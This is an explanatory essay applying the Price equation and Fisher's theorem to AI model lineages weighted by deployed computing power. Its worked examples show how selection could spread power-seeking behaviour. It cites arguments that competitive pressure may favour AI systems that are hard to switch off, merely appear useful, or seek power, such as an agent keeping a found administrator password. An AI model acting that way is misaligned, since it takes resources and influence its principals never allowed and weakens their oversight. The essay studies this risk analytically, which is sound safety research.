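# The Price equation and Fisher's fundamental theorem applied to populations of AI models

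## In what sense do AI models form an evolving population?

In evolutionary biology, the Price equation describes how the average value of a trait changes in a population between generations. It splits the change into a part due to selection, because some members leave more descendants than others, and a part due to imperfect inheritance, because descendants differ from their parents. Fisher's fundamental theorem follows from the equation and relates the rise in average fitness to the heritable variance in fitness. Ronald Fisher published the theorem in 1930, and George Price published the equation in the early 1970s. Neither result depends on genes, and in the last few years researchers have begun to apply them to artificial intelligence (AI) models, which developers copy, modify, deploy and replace.

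The main worry behind this work is that the average AI system in use could become more power-seeking even though no developer wanted this. That could happen if models that grab resources or influence spread faster than models that do not. To tell whether this is happening, or how fast it could happen, researchers first need to define what the population consists of and what counts as a model's descendant.

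### How one model gives rise to another

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which developers set by training the model on data. Copying the weights produces an identical model, but a model can also have changed descendants. Developers can train existing weights further, which is called fine-tuning when they use a small amount of data for a narrower purpose. In distillation, a new model learns to imitate an older model's outputs, and so inherits behaviour without copying weights. Even developers who start again from random weights tend to reuse much of what went into earlier models, such as the architecture, the data and the sequence of training stages.

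Fine-tuning produces family trees. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) defines a model tree as a set of models linked by arrows from parent to child, with a pretrained model at the root and exactly one parent for every other model. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped such families among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models. One tree begins with IBM's Granite 3.1 and has 147 members over five generations. Five of Granite's eighteen children are fine-tunes, and the rest are quantizations, which are compressed versions that store the weights less precisely. Only two of the fine-tunes and none of the quantizations had children of their own. Descent does not always form a tree, because some developers merge several models into one, and a distilled model may start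 from one model's weights and learn from another model's answers.

A *lineage* here is any line of AI models in which each derives from an earlier one by further training, fine-tuning, distillation or a shared training recipe. A *cycle* is one round of training and deployment, and corresponds to a generation. A lineage's *share*, q, is its fraction of all deployed AI computing power, and its *fitness*, w, is the factor by which its deployed computing power grows in one cycle. A lineage that ran on 10,000 chips in the last cycle and runs on 15,000 in this one has a fitness of 1.5. Its share rises only if the computing power of the whole population grew by a smaller factor.

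A *trait score*, z, measures how strongly a model shows some behaviour, for instance as the fraction of test tasks in which the behaviour appears. The behaviour of interest is *power-seeking*, which means acquiring or keeping resources, access or influence beyond what the task and the model's principals (the people or organisations it acts for) allow. An agent seeks power in this sense if it comes across an administrator's password and keeps it for later, but not if it rents servers within an approved budget.

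### Lewontin's conditions

In 1970, the geneticist Richard Lewontin set out biologists' standard test for whether a population can evolve by natural selection. Individuals must vary in their traits, variants must differ in how well they survive and reproduce (differential fitness), and the differences must be heritable, so that offspring tend to resemble their parents. For AI lineages, a simple measure of heritability is the slope of a line fitted to successors' trait scores plotted against their predecessors' scores. A slope of 1 would mean that differences between predecessors carry over in full, and a slope of 0 would mean that a predecessor's score does not help predict its successor's.

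Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that AI development meets all three conditions. He expects variation because companies, armies and private users want different things from their systems and will adapt them accordingly. For heritability he uses the looser word "retention". Developers copy or modify existing models, new models imitate old ones, and AI systems may come to generate the training data for their successors. He argues that even a model built from scratch inherits something, because its developers reuse architectures, data sets and training environments that worked before. He attributes differential fitness to adoption, using web browsers as his example. Chrome added features that users liked, and it propagated as they downloaded it. Internet Explorer lost its users, and Microsoft issued its final version in 2022. Chrome's design has also spread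 through a competitor, Microsoft's newer browser Edge, which shares its underlying technology.

Hendrycks goes much further. He lists traits that could raise an AI system's fitness, including welcome ones, such as accuracy, and unwelcome ones, such as merely appearing useful, being hard to switch off, or seeking power. He concludes that the most influential systems will probably be selfish, meaning that they propagate themselves at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. Whether power-seeking raises fitness in the market is an empirical question, and the answer does not follow from Lewontin's conditions. Those conditions are also very easy to meet. Hendrycks counts retention as satisfied if there is some similarity between one version and the next, which is also true of car models and breakfast cereals. Selection can act on a population that meets the conditions, but they do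 not determine how strongly it acts or on which traits. Hendrycks also accepts that unprecedented global coordination could suppress competition enough to thwart natural selection.

There is some direct evidence on inheritance. Laufer and colleagues found that models from the same family resemble each other more than random pairs do. They also found that two models with the same parent were, on average, more alike than either was to the parent. Ordinary asexual reproduction would not produce this pattern, because with random copying errors each child would differ from the parent in its own way, making siblings less similar to each other than to the parent. The people who fine-tune models evidently push them in similar directions. The comparison used descriptive text about the models, such as their licence, language and task, so it is evidence about the inheritance of labels and only indirectly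 about behaviour.

In 2007, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed a stricter version of Lewontin's recipe that requires inheritance without directional bias. AI development fails this requirement because engineers notice faults in one model and deliberately change the next. The Price equation can still describe such a population because it has a separate term for systematic differences between parents and offspring. But an account of AI evolution that covered only selection among models would leave out much of the change.

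Evolution is also distinct from training, which adjusts a model's weights through a long series of small corrections. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) classes these corrections as development, comparable to the growth of a single organism, rather than as generations. On this view, selection acts among whole trained models and their lineages, when people keep some, build on others and abandon the rest. The paper calls such a population Darwinian if, roughly, successors inherit substantial structure and developers are more likely to copy or build on a lineage the better it does in deployment. It then adds stronger assumptions to predict where the population will go. The Price equation holds without these assumptions, but a forecast over many cycles needs something like them. The assumptions fail if the ranking of models by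 fitness changes with the mix of models in use, if the demands on models shift quickly, or if engineers change the objective itself. The paper concludes that they are more plausible for small experimental populations than for commercial markets.

Researchers also disagree about how close AI has come to evolving without human direction. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry warned in 2026 about what they call evolvable AI, and the philosopher Maarten Boudry answered that they overstate how near a "dangerous Darwinian regime" is. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) invoked the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, found the trio's distinction between "breeder" settings, where humans control the process, and open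 "ecosystem" settings most useful, but warned that regulators will struggle to apply it without measurable thresholds. The distinction affects who could stop a lineage from growing, but it matters little to whether the population evolves. The average trait shifts by the same amount whether a lineage grows because a company assigns it more chips or because its copies spread unattended.

### Computing power, programs, firms or users

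Saying that AI models evolve still leaves open what one counts, and the two most developed mathematical treatments of 2026 count different things.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, define an individual as a fixed quantum of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model. A larger model counts as several individuals, so population size measures computing power, not the number of models. A lineage is a set of individuals that share a heritable policy, such as those from one model family or training recipe. Its offspring are the individuals that continue into the next cycle. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which Lo and Zhao estimate takes roughly three months to a year. At that pace, 25 to 120 AI generations fit into one human generation. Hendrycks, looking further ahead, imagines millions or billions of AI generations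 within a human lifetime, because he expects AI systems to edit their own code many times an hour. The estimates differ partly because of this forecast about technology and partly because the authors define a generation differently.

The definition of a generation can change results as well as speeds. In Lo and Zhao's model, humans restore AI systems after a shared failure and prefer to restore those that have benefited them. If humans offer no other reward, selection can sustain helpful behaviour in at most a fraction p/c of a lineage's actions, where p is the chance of a shared failure in a cycle and c is the fraction of its resources that an individual gives up by helping. Suppose the chance of a failure is 8 percent a year and helping takes 20 percent of resources. With a one-year cycle, the maximum is 0.08/0.20, or 40 percent. With a three-month cycle, the chance per cycle is only about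 2 percent, and if helping still takes 20 percent of resources, the maximum falls to 10 percent. Lo and Zhao acknowledge in a footnote that the bound depends on how one defines a generation.

The choice of individual also affects which behaviour selection favours. In the model, a lineage can gain by mixing helpful and self-serving actions, because its individuals act independently and the mixture protects the lineage when a failure hits all of them. If the whole lineage acted as one, mixing would lose this advantage and selection would generally favour one pure behaviour.

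In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) treats each program as an individual in a population of AI systems that design their own successors. Humans do not control the probabilities with which a program proposes different successors. They do control its fitness, which Harris defines as the computing resources they allocate to its descendants, based on measured performance or their own judgment. A generation is one round of design and has no fixed length in calendar time.

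These definitions can rate the same system very differently. A popular chatbot that cannot write a successor has high fitness under Lo and Zhao's definition if its maker runs more copies in the next cycle, but zero fitness under Harris's, because it has no descendants to receive computing power. Both definitions measure success in computing power, but they differ in who produces the next generation. Harris's definition fits a future in which AI systems do most of the designing. As long as human developers still decide much of what goes into a new model, it leaves out a large part of how lineages continue.

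One could also count every model as one, as Laufer and colleagues do. That is natural for a public repository, but it makes success hard to define. The model with the most children in their data was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, while the most downloaded was a filter that detects explicit images. Such a count also omits commercial models whose weights are private. The bigger problem is that it gives a hobbyist's experiment the same weight as a system with millions of users. Suppose one model has a power-seeking score of 0.1 and uses 90 percent of the computing power, while nine small derivatives with a score of 0.5 share the remaining 10 percent. The average score is 0.46 per model but 0.14 when weighted by computing power. If hobbyists then split the same 10 percent among eighteen such derivatives, the average per model rises to about 0.48, although the amount of power-seeking AI in operation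 has not changed.

Firms are the right unit for asking whether careless developers drive out careful ones. But a firm can replace a cautious model with a power-seeking one without gaining or losing customers, and counting firms would miss that change. Counting users, as in the browser example, suits questions about influence over the public but works poorly when many AI agents work for one client. Lo and Zhao cite OpenAI's report that it ran roughly 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026, which would count as one user. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* raises the more speculative possibility that a new unit of selection could emerge at a higher level and include both humans and AI.

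From here on, the population consists of lineages weighted by deployed computing power, and a cycle lasts three months to a year, as in Lo and Zhao. This weighting comes closest to measuring what matters for the risk, which is the share of the world's AI activity that is power-seeking. It also lets one add up models of very different sizes. Following lineages instead of single files of weights means that a model counts as a successor even if its developers distilled it from an older model or reused an old recipe.

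Computing power is an imperfect measure of influence, since a model with access to a bank's payment system can do more harm than one that writes poems on the same number of chips. A lineage that becomes more efficient may also lose its share of computing power while doing more work. And when a model draws on two older ones, someone has to assign it to one lineage or divide it between them.

With these definitions, the average power-seeking score of the population is z̄ = q₁z₁ + q₂z₂ + …, the sum of each lineage's score multiplied by its share. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), a companion to their paper on coexistence, uses the same kind of share-weighted average to track behaviour in a population of two lineages. The average can change because lineages with higher scores gain share, which is the selection term of the Price equation. It can also change because successors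 score higher or lower than the models they replace, which is the transmission term and gives more weight to lineages that grow faster. The question is how fast the average power-seeking score changes per cycle, and how much each term contributes.

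## What do the Price equation and Fisher's theorem prove?

Both results are algebra about averages, and a small imaginary population shows how they work. Suppose three lineages of AI models, A, B and C, together use all the world's deployed AI computing power. A is the largest and seeks power least often, while C is the smallest, seeks power most often and grows fastest.

| Lineage | Share, q | Power-seeking score, z | Fitness, w | Share after one cycle, q′ |
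|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.417 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.300 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 0.283 |

The average power-seeking score is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.23. The average fitness, calculated the same way, is 1.20, so total computing power grows by 20 percent in the cycle. A runs on as many chips as before but loses share because the rest of the population grew. B grows at the average rate and keeps its 30 percent, while C's share rises to 28.3 percent. The numbers are invented, with power-seeking and growth very tightly linked to make the effect easy to see.

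### Variance and covariance

Variance measures how widely the members of a population spread around their average. The fitnesses of A, B and C differ from their average of 1.20 by −0.2, 0 and +0.5. The variance is the sum of the squared differences, each multiplied by its lineage's share, which is 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.07. Its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.265 and has the same units as fitness. The power-seeking scores differ from their average by −0.13, −0.03 and +0.37, which gives a variance of 0.0361 and a standard deviation of 0.19.

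Covariance measures whether two quantities vary together. Each lineage's difference from mean fitness is multiplied by its difference from mean score, rather than squared. The products are 0.026 for A, 0 for B and 0.185 for C, and weighting them by share gives 0.5 × 0.026 + 0.2 × 0.185 = 0.05. A adds to the covariance because its fitness and score are both below average, which makes their product positive. If the fast-growing lineages had low scores, the covariance would be negative. The average of fitness times score, minus the product of the two averages, gives the same result, 0.326 − 1.20 × 0.23 = 0.05.

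Dividing the covariance by the variance of the scores gives the slope of the best-fit line for fitness against score. Here the slope is 0.05/0.0361, or 1.385, so a lineage that scores 0.1 higher tends to have a fitness about 0.14 higher.

### Deriving the Price equation

The derivation takes only a few lines, but Frank (2012) stresses in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* that it depends on an unusual way of labelling the next population. For each lineage, q′ is the fraction of the next cycle's computing power that goes to its descendants, and z′ is the average score of those descendants. Both numbers carry the ancestor's label. If A's successor scores 0.6, that score counts towards A's z′, even though the new model behaves like C.

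The change in the average score is the new average minus the old one, where Σ means a sum over all lineages:

Δz̄ = Σ q′z′ − Σ qz

The next step is to add and subtract Σ q′z. This is the average the population would have if the lineages had changed in size but the models themselves had stayed the same:

Δz̄ = (Σ q′z − Σ qz) + (Σ q′z′ − Σ q′z)

The change now has two parts, one from shifting shares and one from changed models. What remains is to write both in terms of fitness. A lineage's computing power grows by the factor w and the whole population's by the average w̄, so the new share is q′ = qw/w̄. Putting this into the part that comes from shifting shares gives

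Σ q′z − Σ qz = (Σ qwz − w̄z̄)/w̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄

because the average of a product minus the product of the averages is the covariance. With Δz for the difference z′ − z between a lineage's successors and their predecessor, the part that comes from changed models becomes

Σ q′z′ − Σ q′z = Σ qwΔz/w̄ = E(wΔz)/w̄

where E stands for the share-weighted average. Adding the two gives the Price equation:

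Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

The covariance part is the selection term, and the other part is the transmission term. In the example, the selection term is 0.05/1.2, or 0.0417. If every successor scores the same as its predecessor, the transmission term is zero and the average power-seeking score rises from 0.23 to 0.272. The new shares in the table give the same average directly: 0.417 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.283 × 0.6 = 0.272.

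Price's own examples of selection included a shopper choosing apples, and Mann (2025) gives a numerical version in *The Price Equation Since Price*. Three apples have quality scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the shopper takes only the best. The average rises from 0.5 in the shop to 0.9 in the basket, so the selection term is 0.4. If the shopper first squeezes every apple and each loses 0.05 in quality, the transmission term is −0.05 and the average rises by only 0.35.

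The transmission term covers every cause of change apart from differences in growth. Frank's examples include lightning strikes and new sources of food. For AI lineages, the term would include fine-tuning, a safety fix, or whatever a distilled model fails to learn from its teacher. The term weights each lineage by its new share, so if only C's developers cut their model's score by 0.05, the population average falls by 0.283 × 0.05, or 0.014. If C had kept its old share of 0.2, the same cut would have lowered the average by 0.010.

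Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, explains that the Price equation does not assume a straight-line relationship between a trait and fitness, as some readers object. The covariance always equals the slope of the best-fitting line times the variance of the trait, and that product gives the exact effect of selection on the trait's average however badly the line fits.

The average may still be the wrong thing to watch. Someone worried about highly power-seeking models could set z to 1 for any lineage that scores above 0.5 and to 0 for the others. The average of this new z is the fraction of computing power that such lineages hold, and selection raises it from 0.20 to 0.283. Mann also points out that selection can reduce both extremes of a population without changing the average. Setting z to each lineage's squared distance from the average reveals this kind of change.

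### Heritability and the breeder's equation

Developers can more than offset selection by making each model safer than the last. Suppose every successor scores 0.05 below its predecessor. The transmission term is then −0.05, the net change is 0.0417 − 0.05 ≈ −0.008, and the average falls from 0.23 to about 0.222. Selection still favours power-seeking as strongly as before. A falling average does not show that selection is harmless, because the average would start to rise if the developers stopped making corrections.

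Inheritance can also be imperfect without pushing all scores in the same direction. Suppose heritability is 0.5 and each successor scores halfway between its predecessor and the old population average, a pattern statisticians call regression toward the mean. A's successor scores 0.165, B's 0.215 and C's 0.415. With the new shares, the average rises to 0.251, a gain of about 0.021, which is half the gain under perfect inheritance.

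Plant and animal breeders use this result to predict how much a herd or crop will improve. Their breeder's equation is

R = h²S

where R is the response, meaning the change from one generation to the next, and h² is the heritability. The square is only traditional notation, and in this example h² is simply 0.5. S, the selection differential, is the gap between the average of the parents, weighted by their number of offspring, and the average of their whole generation. If a farmer breeds from cows that give 1,000 litres more than the herd average and the heritability is 0.3, the breeder's equation predicts an improvement of 300 litres. For AI lineages S is the selection term, so R is 0.5 × 0.0417, or 0.021.

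The breeder's equation follows from the Price equation, but only under extra conditions. Suppose a successor's score is

z′ = z̄ + a + h²(z − z̄) + e

where a is a shift common to all lineages, and e is whatever the fitted line leaves unexplained in each one, which averages zero over the original shares. Substituting this into the Price equation gives

Δz̄ = h²Cov(w, z)/w̄ + a + Cov(w, e)/w̄

This reduces to the breeder's equation if there is no common shift and the unexplained part is unrelated to fitness. Both conditions are doubtful for AI. Developers often try to shift a behaviour in all their models at once, and a new model's unexpected power-seeking might make its lineage grow faster or slower. In the table below, the unexplained part is zero, and only heritability and the common shift vary.

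| How successors compare with predecessors | Selection term | Transmission term | Net change | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical scores | +0.042 | 0 | +0.042 | 0.272 |
| Each scores 0.05 lower | +0.042 | −0.050 | −0.008 | 0.222 |
| Heritability 0.5, no common shift | +0.042 | −0.021 | +0.021 | 0.251 |
| Heritability 0.5 and a common shift of −0.05 | +0.042 | −0.071 | −0.029 | 0.201 |

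If each successor scores 0.05 lower than its predecessor, heritability is 1 because the differences between lineages carry over in full. The average can therefore fall even when heritability is high. High heritability preserves the effect of selection, but it does not determine whether developers raise or lower scores across the whole population.

### Fisher's theorem and what it implies for power-seeking

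The derivation did not require z to be a behaviour, so one can also let z be fitness itself. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance, and the selection term becomes Var(w)/w̄. If every lineage's growth factor stays the same in the next cycle, the transmission term is zero and

Δw̄ = Var(w)/w̄

This is the simplest version of Fisher's theorem. In the example, the variance is 0.07, so average fitness rises by 0.07/1.2, or 0.058, from 1.20 to 1.258. Since a variance cannot be negative, average fitness cannot fall under these conditions. Harris derives the same formula in his paper on self-designing AI and shows that average fitness can fall once successors differ appreciably from the models that designed them.

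Fisher's theorem is about average fitness, not power-seeking, so it is a mistake, though a common one, to conclude from it that power-seeking must rise at a rate set by the variance in fitness. If A and C swap power-seeking scores, so that slow-growing A scores 0.6 and fast-growing C scores 0.1, the fitnesses are unchanged and average fitness still rises by 0.058. But the average power-seeking score falls from 0.38 to 0.338, because its covariance with fitness is now −0.05. Selection raises average fitness in both versions, but it raises average power-seeking only with the original scores.

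To calculate how selection changes a trait, one also needs to know how the trait varies with fitness. Frank shows that the selection term for any trait equals the slope of the trait on fitness multiplied by Var(w)/w̄. In the original example, the slope is 0.05/0.07, or 0.714, and multiplying it by 0.058 gives the same 0.042 as before. After the swap, the slope is −0.714.

Fisher's theorem does place an indirect limit on the selection term for power-seeking. Dividing a covariance by the two standard deviations gives a correlation, which always lies between −1 and 1. It follows that

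|Cov(w, z)|/w̄ ≤ σ(w)σ(z)/w̄

where σ stands for the standard deviation and the vertical bars mean that the sign does not matter. In the example the limit is 0.265 × 0.19/1.2, or 0.0419, and the actual selection term is 0.0417. The two are so close because the correlation between fitness and power-seeking is 0.995. With a correlation of 0.1 and the same standard deviations, selection would raise the average by only about 0.004.

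Fisher's theorem and the inequality both depend on the variance in fitness. If lineages grow at nearly the same rate, the theorem gives a small rise in average fitness, and the inequality allows selection to change any trait only a little. If they all grow at the same rate, selection cannot change the average power-seeking score, however much the lineages differ in behaviour. A score between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5, so with the fitness differences in the example, selection could raise average power-seeking by at most 0.11 in a cycle. This limit does not apply to the transmission term. If developers changed their training methods and every successor scored 0.3 higher than its predecessor, the average would rise by 0.3 on top of any change due to selection.

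### What Fisher meant

In his 1930 book, Fisher wrote that the rate of increase in fitness equals the genetic variance in fitness. Many biologists took this to mean that average fitness always rises, which is false in many standard models. Frank (2026) recounts in *Causal attribution by the chain rule* that Fisher objected in 1941, insisting he had never written about the evolution of average fitness and wondering why the geneticist Sewall Wright kept linking the theorem to it. Frank takes the book's opening sentence, "Natural Selection is not Evolution," as the best clue to what Fisher meant.

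Fisher used a regression to predict each individual's fitness from its genes, giving each gene an average effect on fitness. Average fitness can then change because genes become more or less common or because their effects change. Fisher attributed only the first kind of change to natural selection, and calculated it with the average effects held fixed. This part of the change equals the variance in predicted fitness, called the additive genetic variance, divided by average fitness. He attributed the rest to the environment, in which he included changes in a gene's effect caused by other genes becoming more common.

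The same calculation works in the three-lineage example if the power-seeking score takes the place of a gene. The slope of fitness on the score is 1.385, and selection raises the average score by 0.0417. With the slope held fixed, average fitness rises by 1.385 × 0.0417, or 0.0577. This is slightly less than the 0.0583 obtained from the full variance in fitness, because the straight line relating fitness to the score does not capture all of that variance.

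Holding the environment fixed matters a great deal for AI, because average fitness in this population is the growth factor of all deployed computing power. If the supply of chips again limits total growth to 20 percent in the next cycle, the three lineages cannot all keep growing at their old rates, because C now makes up more of the population. If scarcity slows them all by the same proportion, their growth factors fall to about 0.954, 1.144 and 1.621, and average fitness returns to 1.20. In Fisher's terms, selection contributed +0.058 and the environment −0.058. The scarcity does not weaken selection for power-seeking, because it reduces the covariance and the average fitness by the same proportion, leaving their ratio unchanged.

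In 1972, Price showed that Fisher's theorem was correct as a statement about this partial change, apart from a misprint or two in the proof. He did not think the theorem was very significant. Warren Ewens reached a similar interpretation in 1989. According to Frank, both saw that Fisher was trying to assign causes to change, but they disputed his definitions and his view of what counts as an effect of natural selection. Critics find it misleading to isolate selection when selection itself alters the effects of genes. Frank compares Fisher's method to studying gravity separately from the path of a falling object, which also depends on friction and the object's starting point. He sees no way to settle the disagreement and recommends understanding both views.

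Fisher's theorem holds as a statement about the partial change due to selection even when average fitness falls. It forecasts average fitness only if each lineage's fitness carries over unchanged, and that condition fails in Harris's model. Fisher's focus on single genes suits organisms that reproduce sexually, because mating breaks up combinations of genes while the genes themselves pass on. A copied AI model keeps all its traits together, so differences in fitness that come from combinations of traits can also be inherited, unless developers merge the model with another.

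Which part of the change matters depends on the question. Frank points out that economists split wage gaps in the same way. One part of a gap between two groups comes from differences in, say, education, and another comes from differences in what the groups are paid for the same education. Economists often care most about the second part because it may reveal discrimination, although it corresponds to the part Fisher set aside. Someone studying AI might likewise care more about whether customers have begun to reward or punish power-seeking than about how much selection has already shifted the population.

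### Is the Price equation only accounting?

The Price equation follows from the definitions of share, fitness and average, so no observation could contradict it. Critics have therefore questioned whether it is useful. In 2012, the economist Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that, to win, you have to score one goal more than your opponent. Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield called it a mirage that can fool people into thinking they have built a model. Van Veelen argued in *The problem with the price equation* (2020) that the equation's regression coefficients have no meaningful interpretation without assumptions about how traits affect fitness, and that ignoring this had damaged the study of social evolution.

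Frank accepts that the equation is a tautology and believes he was the first to call it one, but he does not consider this a weakness. Much of mathematics consists of writing the same object in different forms, and some forms make a problem easier to solve or reveal a relationship that was hard to see. He adds that models in population genetics can follow a population over many generations only because they start with more assumptions, and that the Price equation can do the same if given those assumptions. Gardner defends the football advice. A child who has never seen the game needs to be told that the team with more goals wins. In his view, the equation similarly defines selection, and more specific models are needed to predict what selection will do.

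These replies do not fully answer the objection, because van Veelen's newer work concerns how people interpret the numbers. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (van Veelen, 2025) shows that each statistical model of how a trait affects fitness has its own Price-like equation, and that all of these equations are exact. Van Veelen simulated a population with 2,500 parents at each of eleven trait values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The expected number of offspring was 1 plus the square of the trait value, so the true coefficient was 0 on the trait and 1 on its square. The ordinary Price equation, which fits a straight line, described the change in the population perfectly but gave the trait a coefficient of 0.984 instead of 0. A version that also included the square described the change just as well and gave coefficients of 0.040 and 0.944, close to the true values.

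A straight line fitted to one population can mispredict selection once the population changes. With van Veelen's curve, the line's slope would be about 0.2 if the trait values were spread evenly around 0.1, and about 1.8 if they were spread evenly around 0.9. Someone who measured the slope when the values were near 0.1 and assumed it would stay constant would badly underestimate selection when they were near 0.9. In the three-lineage example, the fitted line predicts a fitness of about 2.13 for a new lineage with a power-seeking score of 0.9. That may be too high, because no lineage in the example scores above 0.6 and customers might abandon a model that grabbed resources so often.

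Price had a related complaint about his own equation. *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, a history that draws on the recollections of early workers in the field, cites an August 1973 letter in which Price told the biologist W. D. Hamilton that the equation was less useful than he had thought, because it did not separate selection pressure from the properties of the population. In the example, the covariance of 0.05 depends on both how steeply fitness rises with power-seeking and how widely the lineages differ in power-seeking. Writing it as a slope of 1.385 times a variance of 0.0361 separates the two for one cycle, but the slope may itself depend on the make-up of the population, as van Veelen's simulation shows.

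A positive covariance also does not show that power-seeking caused a lineage to grow. C might have grown because it was cheaper or more capable, or because it was lucky. *Natural Selection beyond Life?*, a workshop report, notes that chance can inflate the covariance, and chance matters more when a few lineages hold most of the computing power and a single large contract can change their shares. Gardner's remedy is to use each lineage's expected fitness instead of its actual growth. But *A stochastic version of the Price equation* shows that this leaves out some effects of randomness on evolution, and that the original equation is exact only once one knows how many descendants each member had and what they were like.

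The Price equation cannot forecast anything by itself, as its critics argue and its defenders mostly agree. In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, Frank (2025) uses it to describe natural selection and the training of neural networks in a single formula, and says that the formula is not an empirical hypothesis. An equation that fits both processes cannot show whether power-seeking will spread, but it can rule out some explanations. If average power-seeking rises while successors are no more power-seeking than their predecessors, the more power-seeking lineages must have grown faster on the whole. If it rises while all lineages grow at the same rate, successors must be more power-seeking on average than their predecessors.

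The equation also shows that someone would have to measure the lineages' shares, growth and scores, and the scores of their successors. A forecast requires a further assumption about how these will change. Van Veelen suggests checking that the quantities a model treats as constants stay constant when the population changes. For AI lineages, that means measuring the slope of growth against power-seeking in more than one cycle before using it to predict the next.

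## How fast would selection spread a power-seeking trait?

The Price equation predicts the first step of selection, and a principle named after the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane predicts where selection ends. *Inhomogeneous maps and mathematical theory of selection* points out that predicting the steps in between requires further information. The simplest assumption is that each lineage keeps the same fitness in every cycle and that successors score exactly as their predecessors did. Lineages A, B and C from the earlier example then keep multiplying by 1.0, 1.2 and 1.7 each cycle.

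| Cycles elapsed | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Average score | Variance of scores | Rise in the next cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.230 | 0.036 | 0.042 |
| 2 | 0.331 | 0.286 | 0.383 | 0.320 | 0.050 | 0.051 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.259 | 0.491 | 0.371 | 0.052 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 0.122 | 0.183 | 0.695 | 0.466 | 0.042 | 0.037 |
| 10 | 0.012 | 0.044 | 0.945 | 0.577 | 0.009 | 0.007 |

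The average power-seeking score rises from 0.23 to 0.32 after two cycles, 0.47 after five and 0.58 after ten. The rise speeds up at first and is fastest in the third cycle. Extending the first cycle's rise in a straight line would predict an average of 0.65 after ten cycles, which is higher than any lineage's score.

The speed changes because selection depends on differences between models. At the start, C is a minority and most computing power runs models with low scores. The variance of the scores grows as C approaches half of the population, because high and low scorers become more evenly balanced. After that, C displaces the others and the variance shrinks, falling to about a quarter of its original value after ten cycles. The variance in fitness also shrinks toward zero, so average fitness climbs from 1.20 to 1.67 but can never exceed C's 1.7.

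The average score cannot pass 0.6 either, because it cannot exceed the highest individual score. Selection can make C more common without making it more power-seeking. Lo and Zhao find the same limit in their model of coexistence, where selection cannot produce the fastest-growing behaviour unless some lineage already shows it. An average above 0.6 would require a new variant, such as a fine-tuned version of C that scores 0.9. Developers could introduce such a variant by accident in a single cycle, but it would start with a tiny share.

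### From 1 percent to half

To see how long a rare type takes to spread, suppose that a fraction q of all computing power runs power-seeking models and the rest runs models of another type. The odds of the power-seeking type are q/(1 − q), so a share of 1 percent means odds of 1 to 99, and a share of 50 percent means even odds. In each cycle the power-seeking type grows by a factor w₁ and the other type by w₂, which multiplies the odds by w₁/w₂. After t cycles,

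odds = starting odds × (w₁/w₂)ᵗ

To go from 1 percent to 50 percent, the odds must increase 99-fold. This takes ln 99/ln(w₁/w₂) cycles, where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Growth advantage per cycle | Cycles from 1% to 50% | With three-month cycles | With one-year cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 462 | 115 years | 462 years |
| 10% | 48 | 12 years | 48 years |
| 50% | 11 | 2.8 years | 11 years |
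| 100% (a doubling) | 7 | 1.7 years | 7 years |

The formula holds as long as the ratio of the two fitnesses stays constant, so a chip shortage that slows both types by the same factor makes no difference. If customers start avoiding power-seeking models once these become common, the ratio falls and the spread slows or stops.

The type's share grows slowly while it is rare. With a 10 percent advantage, it rises by only a tenth of a percentage point in the first cycle, compared with 2.4 points in a cycle that starts at 50 percent. After 24 cycles, half the time it takes to reach 50 percent, its share is still only 9 percent. An observer tracking the share in percentage points could easily miss this growth, even though the odds rise by 10 percent every cycle.

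The time a trait takes to spread depends only weakly on its starting share. With a 10 percent advantage, a type that starts at 1 percent of the population needs 48 cycles to reach half, while one that starts a hundred times rarer, at 0.01 percent, needs 97. In their companion paper on adaptation, Lo and Zhao call the extra delay for a rare lineage the "seed penalty". They show that as the initial share q shrinks, the expected delay grows in proportion to the logarithm of 1/q, divided by the lineage's growth advantage. If no models carry the trait, selection alone can never spread it, but learning can introduce the behaviour directly.

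Suppose the new version of C appears after ten cycles with 1 percent of computing power and a fitness of 1.9. Its advantage over the original C, which by then makes up almost the whole population, is about 12 percent, so by the same formula it would need roughly 41 more cycles to reach half. The first ten cycles moved the average by 0.35 because C already had a fifth of the population and grew much faster than its rivals. The next large move would take about four times as long, even though the new version grows faster than any earlier one.

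### How long is a cycle in practice?

Three months can seem too long for a cycle because AI companies release new models so often. In 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI examined which models had led its capabilities index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Seventeen models then held the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks. If a cycle lasted seven weeks, a type with a 10 percent advantage would grow from 1 percent to half of the population in about six and a half years.

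But a cycle ends only when a lineage has redeployed its computing power on the successor, and the leader can change without that happening. The lead often passes between companies, so a new leader may not be a successor of the old one. Epoch AI counts any increase in the estimated score as a change of leader, even if the difference is within the margin of error. A model can also top a list of benchmark scores on the day of its release, before many customers have moved to it.

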